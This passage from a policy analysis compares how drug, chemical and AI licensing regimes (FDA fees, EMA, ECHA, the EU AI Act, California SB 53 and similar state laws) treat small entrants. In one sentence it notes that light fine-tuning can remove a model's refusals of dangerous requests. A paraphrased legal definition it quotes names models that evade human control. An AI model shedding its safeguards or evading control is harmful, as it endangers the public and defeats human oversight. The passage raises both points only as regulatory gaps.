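Congress has renewed the fee law six times since 1992, most recently in 2022, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027. Only the fees expire, because the duty to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it comes from older laws with no end date.

If Congress missed the renewal deadline, firms would still need approval, but the FDA would lose the income that pays for most of its reviewers. At the end of September 2025, the FDA had reserves for about 11.5 weeks. Incumbents could keep selling their approved drugs during a lapse, while newcomers would wait longer for permission to compete. That threat puts pressure on Congress to renew, but renewal can still come late, as in 2022, when the president signed it on the day the old law expired.

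Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry's trade associations. The resulting "commitment letter" sets out the deadlines and other promises the agency makes in return for the fees. The agency consults patients and consumers far less. The log on FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page (the eighth version of the law) lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other groups. At a half-hour meeting in May 2026, the agency told patient and consumer groups that its negotiations with industry had ended, according to FDA (2026) minutes.

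The proposed agreement leaves the review deadlines unchanged (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). Much of the argument this time was about moving research to the United States. The FDA first wanted to charge firms $10 million if they ran their first human trial abroad (BioCentury, *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy*, 2026). Industry negotiators replied that this would upset a fee structure meant to limit the risks of drug development (FDA, January minutes, 2026). The agency settled for halving the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial in the United States.

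The big companies won that concession, but it also helps small ones. If the fee were charged at the first human trial, a start-up would have to pay it before knowing whether its drug worked and years before having any sales.

The agreement would also limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. Foreign applicants have received about a quarter of these waivers since 2022, so the change would affect only a few firms a year. However, it would turn a measure that protects all entrants into one that also protects American firms from foreign entrants. It would also need a workable definition of "based in the United States", because a foreign company could set up an American subsidiary to apply.

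Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Amgen were among the companies represented at the November 2025 meeting on this proposal. All the companies there already had approved drugs, so none could have claimed the waiver. They had an obvious opportunity to use the renewal to shut out rivals, but instead they asked how the FDA would define "US-based" and worried that the change might affect treatments for unmet medical needs. The biotechnology trade association BIO, a lead negotiator, later listed the restriction among the features of the deal that promote American innovation (BIO, 2026).

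### Does an expiry date discipline the regulator?

The renewals make the FDA account for its performance. Under the new agreement, independent assessors would examine how the agency handles first reviews, and it would end two pilot schemes, at least partly because few firms used them. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a net cut of $48.3 million in the programme's base revenue. A permanent fee law would give the agency less reason to agree to such terms.

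But the discipline comes mainly from the industry, which cares a great deal about speed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected their figures but kept their conclusion. If they are right, a bargain between the agency and drug makers harmed some patients.

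A 2018 Senate report complained that FDA user fee negotiations produced policy changes that needed new legislation and presumed that Congress would pass it. Congress does not accept everything in these agreements. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) expects it to keep the core of the current one, as it has before, but is less sure about the provisions that favour American research. The FDA must send the package to Congress by 15 January 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official doesn't expect the November 2026 elections to prevent renewal.

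American states have tried the stronger version, in which the licence requirement itself expires. About 35 states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many of which covered the boards that license occupations. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. That record fits Yandle's view that the beneficiaries of a rule will defend it, but it could also mean that many of the licences were worth keeping.

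Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the state, and the next year legislators brought licensing back. An expiry date can remove a rule that is seldom needed until something goes badly wrong, and AI licensing would be that kind of rule.

For an AI law, the choice of what expires matters as much as the date. If the licence requirement lapses, developers can release dangerous models without approval. If only the authority's funding lapses, new applicants have to wait while incumbents keep selling. A legislature could avoid both problems by putting the expiry date on the thresholds and fees and keeping the old ones in force until it agrees on new ones, but this would remove some of the pressure to act that a real deadline creates.

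### Why established firms get faster approvals

Larger and older drug companies tend to get their products approved faster than smaller and newer ones. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed that a regulator could produce this pattern, which looks like evidence of regulatory capture, without doing anyone a favour.

In Carpenter's model, the regulator decides when to stop gathering evidence and approve a product. Approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation and is hard to undo, but patients and their doctors press it to hurry if it waits. The more uncertain it is about a product, the more it gains by waiting. The regulator has more information about an established firm with a long record.

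Under the same safety standard, a firm with a good record can win approval sooner than an unknown firm. Suppose the agency approves a drug once it puts the odds that the drug is safe at 19 to 1 or better, and each month of review without a bad surprise doubles those odds. If the agency starts at 9 to 1 because the firm has a good record, the odds pass 19 to 1 after two months. If it starts at even odds because it knows nothing about the firm, they pass 19 to 1 after five.

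Pressure from patients gives the first company to arrive a second advantage. Patients push hardest for the first treatment for a disease and less for later ones, so the first company gets a faster decision. A firm entering an established market usually arrives late and therefore waits longer.

Experience with the paperwork may also explain part of the gap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that problems with factories are a leading cause of rejections and delays, even when the clinical evidence is strong. A first-time applicant has less practice getting a factory through inspection. The proposed fee agreement would add a meeting about manufacturing three to six months before a firm applies, and another after the inspection. The meetings should help newcomers most, since a large company already has staff who know what the inspectors want.

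In Carpenter's explanation, entrants wait longer even though the regulator isn't showing favouritism. Rules against lobbying or against officials taking jobs in industry would not close this gap in waiting times. An AI authority would have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar developer, but it could narrow the gap by relying on tests of the model instead of confidence in the firm.

### The European Medicines Agency

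The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the whole EU. Experts from the member states examine the application and make a recommendation, and the European Commission then issues an authorisation valid in every member state. A small firm therefore pays the fixed cost of one application instead of 27. This saving is also relevant to proposals for an international body to license AI firms directly.

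The European Medicines Agency has had an office for small and medium-sized firms since 2005. To qualify as one, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either no more than 50 million euros in annual turnover or no more than 43 million in total assets. A micro-enterprise has fewer than ten employees and no more than 2 million euros in turnover or assets. The same definitions apply across much of EU law, including the AI Act, which requires lower assessment fees for small firms.

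The rules that created the office cut the price of scientific advice and inspections by 90 percent for small firms and let them defer the application fee until the agency reached a decision. If the agency rejected a drug even though the firm had sought and followed advice on its trials, it waived the application fee. The agency also translated the product information that small firms must supply in all the EU's official languages. A new fee law took effect in January 2025 and kept discounts for small firms.

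In one respect, deferring a fee helps an entrant more than discounting it. The FDA's fee is due when the firm applies, when its money is nearly gone and its product is still unapproved. Under the European arrangement, a successful firm paid when it was about to start selling, and a firm that had followed the agency's advice did not have to pay if its application was refused. The agency thus took on part of the risk that more than doubled the prize a start-up needed in the first section's example.

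The advice itself is probably worth more than either form of relief. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications* (Regnstrom, Koenig and colleagues, 2010) examined 188 applications that the agency decided between 2004 and 2007. Larger companies succeeded more often than small ones. Companies that had asked for scientific advice did much better than the rest, but only if they followed it.

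Some of that difference must come from money, because a firm that can afford the larger trial the agency recommends is likely to be stronger in other ways. Even so, cheap advice before trials begin can keep a small firm from spending all its money on the wrong one. An AI licensing authority could offer similar help by telling developers which safety tests it would accept before they run them.

### The European Chemicals Agency and false claims to be small

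Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. This is mostly registration rather than licensing, because the agency checks that the file is complete but does not have to approve the substance. The amount of safety data required rises with tonnage, regardless of company size. The EU phased in the duty for existing substances, with deadlines in 2010 for the largest volumes and 2018 for the smallest.

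The fee, by contrast, depends on both tonnage and company size. Under the European Commission's 2015 schedule, a company that registered a substance alone in the highest tonnage band paid the following amounts. The Commission has since raised its standard fees for inflation.

| Size of company | Fee in euros | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 33,699 | none |
| Medium | 21,904 | 35 percent |
| Small | 11,795 | 65 percent |
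| Micro | 1,685 | 95 percent |

As with drugs, the test data for a chemical usually cost more than the registration fee. Companies that register the same substance must normally share their test results, so a latecomer buys access from the firms that paid for the tests instead of repeating them. This spreads a fixed cost over more firms, but it also means that entrants buy from their future competitors, and small companies complained about the prices. Since 2016, EU rules have required the sellers to itemise their costs.

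Companies declared their own size when they registered, and ECHA later checked a selection of them. Around half of those it checked were larger than they had declared, but the share among all small registrants may differ because the agency did not check everyone. Not all the errors were dishonest, since many companies had counted only their own staff and turnover and left out those of their owners and sister companies.

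A company that has understated its size must pay the rest of the fee and an additional administrative charge. In 2014 the EU's General Court annulled the charge the agency had imposed on Spraylat, a German company, because it was out of proportion to the fee the company had avoided.

The court's objection limits how far a regulator can rely on large penalties. Let S be the amount a company saves by understating its size, q the chance that the agency checks it, and A the extra charge if it is caught. A dishonest company that cares only about money will lie if

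(1 − q) × S > q × A

In the highest band, a large company that claimed to be a micro-enterprise would save 32,014 euros. If the agency checks one company in ten, the charge for a false claim must be at least nine times the saving, or about 288,000 euros, to make lying unprofitable. If a court allows a charge of only twice the saving, the agency has to check one company in three.

Alternatively, an agency can verify a firm's size before granting the discount, as ECHA does for biocides such as disinfectants and insect repellents. Applicants must first submit their accounts and ownership details. This prevents most false claims, but it gives every honest small firm another form to complete and another decision to wait for. An AI authority could reasonably check all applicants in advance, because there would be few of them and much more than a fee would be at stake, especially if small developers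 were exempt from safety tests.

An AI licensing law would have to decide which investors to count when measuring a company's size. The FDA adds the staff of companies that control the applicant or share its controlling owner. The EU's definition of a small business also counts partial owners. If another business owns between 25 and 50 percent of a company, the company must add the same percentage of that business's staff and turnover to its own, with exceptions for venture capital funds and some other investors.

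Suppose a cloud-computing company with 100,000 employees buys 30 percent of an AI start-up with 20 employees, without gaining control of it. The start-up would still have 20 employees under the FDA's test, but it would have 30,020 under the EU's and get no relief. The EU test makes it harder for a large firm to escape the rules by placing a risky project in a nominally independent start-up. But it could also deny relief to a real entrant whose only affordable source of computing power is a large investor.

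## The European Union's AI Act: relief for small firms and a compute threshold

Like EU chemicals law, the EU's AI Act sets most duties by product and uses firm size mainly to reduce charges, paperwork and fines. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies in stages and covers any firm that puts AI on the EU market. The EU amended it in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

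### Tiers by use and tiers by model

The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans some uses, including, since 2 December 2026, apps that make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. It classes others as high-risk, including selecting job applicants, marking students' work, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and keeping products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records, let people oversee the system, and test its accuracy and security. Chatbots and systems that generate images, sound or text carry a lighter duty, mostly to disclose that AI is involved. Most other uses carry hardly any duties.

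A system on the list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The developer decides whether the system qualifies, but must record that decision and register the system.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check of the system against the Act's requirements. Developers do this check themselves for most of the listed uses. For some products and some biometric systems, an independent body does it, which comes close to licensing.

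Separate tiers apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are built into other firms' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The developer must document the model, give information about it to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

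The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but needs no permission to train or release the model. A start-up that trained such a model and sold it as a hiring tool would have to meet the obligations for both systemic-risk models and high-risk systems.

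### Relief for small firms, article by article

The Act uses the EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized firm, which has fewer than 250 employees. The Digital Omnibus extended part of the relief to "small mid-caps", which a Council of the EU document defines as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either no more than 150 million euros in turnover or no more than 129 million euros in total assets.

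| Relief for high-risk systems | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower conformity-assessment fees | Yes | No |
| Free entry to national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes, with an office in the EU | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, if no other business holds a large stake | No |
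| Lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned uses |

Article 62 requires lower assessment fees for small firms, in proportion to their size and market. It sets no percentage, so the saving depends on whoever sets the fees. Firms that assess their own systems pay no fee, so the reduction does not help them.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have one running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. Under Articles 58 and 62, small firms pay nothing to take part, apart from exceptional costs, and those with an office in the EU get priority. The regulator must answer an application within three months. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but must still pay for any damage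 it causes. It also receives a report on leaving, which assessors must take into account in its favour.

The sandbox, like early advice from the European Medicines Agency, may be worth more to a small firm than any discount. But priority access will help little if regulators can supervise only a few projects at a time.

Article 11 lets small firms and mid-caps describe their systems on a simplified form, which the Commission must write and assessors must accept. The form must still cover everything on the Act's standard list.

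Developers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Article 17 lets them scale this system to the size of their organisation, as long as it remains as rigorous. Article 63 also allows small firms to simplify parts of it, an option that only micro-enterprises had until July 2026. With some exceptions, a firm loses this option if another business owns a quarter or more of the firm, so the start-up in the earlier example that sold a 30 percent stake to a cloud-computing company would need the full system.

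Article 99 limits fines for breaking the high-risk rules to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small firms and mid-caps. A small firm with a turnover of 10 million euros therefore risks at most 300,000 euros. For banned uses, the limit is 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, and only small firms get the lower figure. The GDPR does not reduce its maximum fines for small firms in this way.

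### What compliance is likely to cost

Cost estimates for the high-risk duties differ, partly because they measure different things. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system for certain high-risk systems. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, puts the cost at 29,300 euros per system per year.

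The Korean figure matches one from a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. They listed the tasks, such as checking data and arranging human oversight, that the draft law would add for a typical system that cost 170,000 euros to develop. They estimated the working time for each task and multiplied it by typical wages. The total was 29,277 euros, or 17 percent of the development cost.

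The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, used the 17 percent figure to predict that the Act would cost Europe's economy 31 billion euros over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems, and only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work. Their reply is convincing for the economy as a whole but less reassuring for entrants, since new firms are the most likely to have none of the procedures in place.

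Quality management is probably the larger barrier. The 2021 study estimated that building a quality management system from scratch would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,000 a year for maintenance. The set-up alone would take at least 19 percent of annual sales for a firm with sales of 1 million euros, compared with at most 0.03 percent for a firm with sales of 1 billion. Article 63 therefore addresses the right cost, but the saving depends on how much the Commission's guidelines let small firms leave out.

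All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) attributes a widely quoted saving of 5 billion euros by 2029 to a wider package that also changes the EU's rules on data protection and cookies, so that figure does not measure the relief in the AI Act alone.

### A small developer of a very capable model

A small firm that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP gets almost none of this relief. The lower assessment fees, the simplified form and the lighter quality management apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model does not need a conformity assessment.

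The lower ceiling on fines does not apply to its duties as a model developer either. Under Article 101, in force since August 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of any general-purpose model up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of 10 million euros could therefore be fined one and a half times that amount, which is 50 times the maximum for a firm of the same size that breaks the high-risk rules. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a firm, but investors still have to account for the risk.

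Small developers still get some help. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must supply templates and an information platform, in addition to the Commission's online compliance tools. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and its reporting commitments should reflect differences in their size. If the AI Office sets up the EU-level sandbox, a small developer could test a product built on its own model there. But it would still have to do the safety testing, incident reporting and security work required for models with systemic risk.

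The lack of relief makes sense for safety, because small firms can afford to train models this large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, 10^25 FLOP cost about $8 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. Two young firms, Inflection and Mistral, had models at or above the threshold by 2024. The tier makes no allowance for a firm's size, so a start-up that crosses the threshold takes on the same list of duties as Google.

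### Open models and firms that modify them

Developers of any size get some relief if they release a general-purpose model openly. To qualify, they must release it under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They need not keep the technical documentation or prepare information for firms that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a legal representative there. All of them must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

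The exemption also ends if the developer makes money from access to the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude developers who charge for commercial use while letting others use the model free. They also exclude developers who collect personal data in return for access, unless they collect it strictly for security. This favours firms with other sources of income, such as a large company that can give a model away to attract cloud customers, over start-ups that may have only the model to sell.

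Many more firms modify existing models than train their own. Under the same guidelines, a firm counts as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if it modifies an existing model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

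Suppose that a start-up adapts an open model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

one-third threshold = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The start-up fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on 1 billion tokens of medical text:

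modification = 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The start-up has used one five-thousandth of the compute that would make it a model provider, so it has no duties as one. To reach the threshold, it would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens. If it sells the result as a diagnostic tool for hospitals, however, it will probably have to meet the high-risk duties for medical devices.

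If the original developer keeps its training compute secret and a firm modifying the model cannot estimate it, the firm uses a fixed figure as its threshold. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, that figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would lower the threshold from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a 63-fold drop. The medical start-up would still be far below it, but a firm doing heavier retraining could acquire duties because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

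A firm that does cross the threshold is responsible only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It could still reach the highest tier, because the Act counts cumulative compute. If a firm added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 70-billion-parameter model, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, just above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

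The one-third test favours entrants but is a poor guide to danger, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests using a minute fraction of the original compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission may therefore be able to act against small but dangerous modifications, but the more often it does so, the less start-ups can rely on the figure.

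### How the compute threshold can change

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, but sets no date for checking whether they do. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

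Crossing the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, but it must prove this or the duties stay. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

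Designation partly closes the gap left by a compute threshold, because the Commission can designate a small model that has dangerous abilities. But it applies only to general-purpose models, so it would probably not cover a specialised chemistry model like the one that proposed nerve agents in the 2022 experiment.

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below that level but could not be sure. Where developers had disclosed hardware details or the size of the model and its training data, Epoch's researchers based their estimates on those. Otherwise they often inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models with known compute. With errors that large, outsiders could hardly tell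 if a firm had stopped just below the threshold.

The number must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The tier already covers a wide range of training compute. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 46 times the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold to spare entrants, it will have to rely on designation to catch smaller models that are as capable as today's large ones.

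The Act does schedule reviews of other matters, including a yearly review by the Commission of the lists of banned and high-risk uses. By August 2028, the Commission must also report on several parts of the law, considering how many firms have entered the market and how many of them are small. Few laws require evidence on entry so directly. But by then the duties for the listed high-risk uses will have applied for only eight months, and those for products will just be starting. A broader review is due by August 2029.

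### Who gains from the Digital Omnibus

Besides extending relief to mid-caps, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 16 months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties of model developers and the fines for breaching them did not change.

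Supporters argue that growing firms need protection from a sudden jump in duties. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* calls this jump a "cliff-edge". Parliament's committees proposed higher limits of 1,000 employees and 200 million euros in turnover. According to the new law's preamble, mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than smaller firms but have similar trouble with paperwork. Raising the threshold should also give firms less incentive to bunch just below it.

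A firm still loses simplified quality management, reduced assessment fees and free entry to national sandboxes when it reaches 250 employees. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the law gives mid-caps priority access to sandboxes, but that priority applies only to the EU-level sandbox, which does not have to exist yet. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the industry association ACT, welcomes the changes but says gaps remain.

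Opponents of this relief argue that people affected by an AI system need the same protection whatever the size of its developer. A hiring tool from a firm with 600 employees can reject as many applicants as one from a much larger firm. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups think the EU's deregulation goes too far, while industry finds it too slow. The relief for mid-caps removes little protection, because it mainly simplifies paperwork and lowers the maximum fine while leaving the safety requirements in place. Lower fines may still make some firms less careful.

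The postponement is a stronger example. It delays the duties for firms of every size, leaving job applicants and borrowers without the protection in the meantime. It also doesn't make eventual compliance cheaper, except to the extent that firms would otherwise have had to guess how to comply because the standards were late. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only buy time.

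The delay also gives incumbents an advantage over later entrants. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches one a month later must meet them. The postponement gave established firms another 16 months to launch exempt products. Many systems will soon lose the exemption because developers update them so often, but until then developers have a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would make the systems safer.

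## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU's duties for the most powerful models apply regardless of the developer's size. California, New York and Illinois instead combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, so a small company has fewer duties than Google even if it trains an equally large model. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that used training cost instead of revenue.

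### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of its successor. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it was not a licensing law, because no authority had to approve a model. A new state board could have updated the definition of a covered model.

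A model had to meet both conditions, so it was exempt if it cost too little to train or used too little compute. At the price estimated earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about $8 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the price of computing halves, the same money buys about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and every model trained with less than that is exempt. A fixed dollar threshold therefore corresponds to more compute as computing gets cheaper. This keeps smaller firms from becoming subject to duties written for the largest, but it also exempts models that the law would have covered a few years earlier.

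Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His message warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Taken alone, that is a reason to cover more models, but Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and SB 1047's duties would have been hardest to bear for small developers of such models.

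Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They added that such thresholds could catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

### The two tiers of SB 53

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. It uses a revenue threshold despite the experts' warning, but only to separate the upper tier from the lower one. A developer enters the lower tier by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or by starting to. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every such frontier developer must do the following:

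- publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger
- make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who work on these risks report dangers without punishment

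The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control.

A frontier developer joins the upper tier if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

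The tiers differ more than these lists suggest, because only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek that penalty from it. Although its employees can still sue over retaliation, the lower tier is close to a full exemption in practice. This favors entrants but weakens the law against small developers, which may already have less to lose from a lawsuit.

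Start-ups that build on other firms' models are probably not covered by the law. The compute threshold counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, but a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The law defines affiliates by control, as the FDA does. The start-up in the earlier example, which sold 30 percent of its shares to a cloud-computing company, would therefore count only its own revenue.

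### What the legislature removed

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, rather than $500 million. In the earlier example, a firm facing $5 million a year in compliance costs needed $50 million in extra sales to make up for crossing a threshold. That is half the sales of a firm at the old threshold, but only a tenth at the new one. The higher threshold therefore gives firms little reason to bunch below it, but it exempts firms with several hundred million dollars in sales.

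The legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The higher threshold had already exempted smaller firms. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take at most 0.4 percent of revenue from any firm in the upper tier, so dropping the requirement mainly helped the incumbents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state now has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

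California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass as a new law. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. In the EU, the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's procedure gives investors more certainty about who will be covered, but it is slower and gives everyone who gains from the existing thresholds a chance to lobby against each change.

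The department may propose criteria based on what models can do, but it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Last year's revenue and planned compute both meet the first two conditions well. Nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it, so these conditions favour the measures already in the law. The legislature acknowledged the weakness that Newsom had pointed out, stating in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require further legislation.

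SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the National Law Review describes as a way to give researchers and start-ups affordable computing. In the entry condition from the first section, p × V > C + L, the cluster would lower the development cost C, while the law's other provisions for small firms limit the compliance cost L. But the act appropriated no money, and the CalCompute provision takes effect only when the legislature funds it. Even then, it would only create a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, estimate its cost and suggest sources of funding. The consortium must deliver its report by 1 January 2027 and dissolves when it does.

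A cluster could help a start-up train or adapt a modest model. It would be less help to a start-up that wants to challenge the leaders, since a single training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $80 million at 2024 prices. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a separate bill, proposed a similar cluster called ILCompute, but the law that Illinois enacted did not include one.

### New York and Illinois

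New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the original text combined a technical threshold with thresholds for a developer's training spending, both per model and in total. After pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained a weaker version, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million for the upper tier, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The amended test excludes from the upper tier a laboratory that has spent heavily on training but sold nothing, which the original test could have included.

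Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Their definitions and thresholds match, but some duties differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Upper tier | Also more than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
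| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit for the upper tier | No | No | From 2028 |
| Filing with the state for the upper tier | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Charge for the upper tier | None | Yes | Yes |
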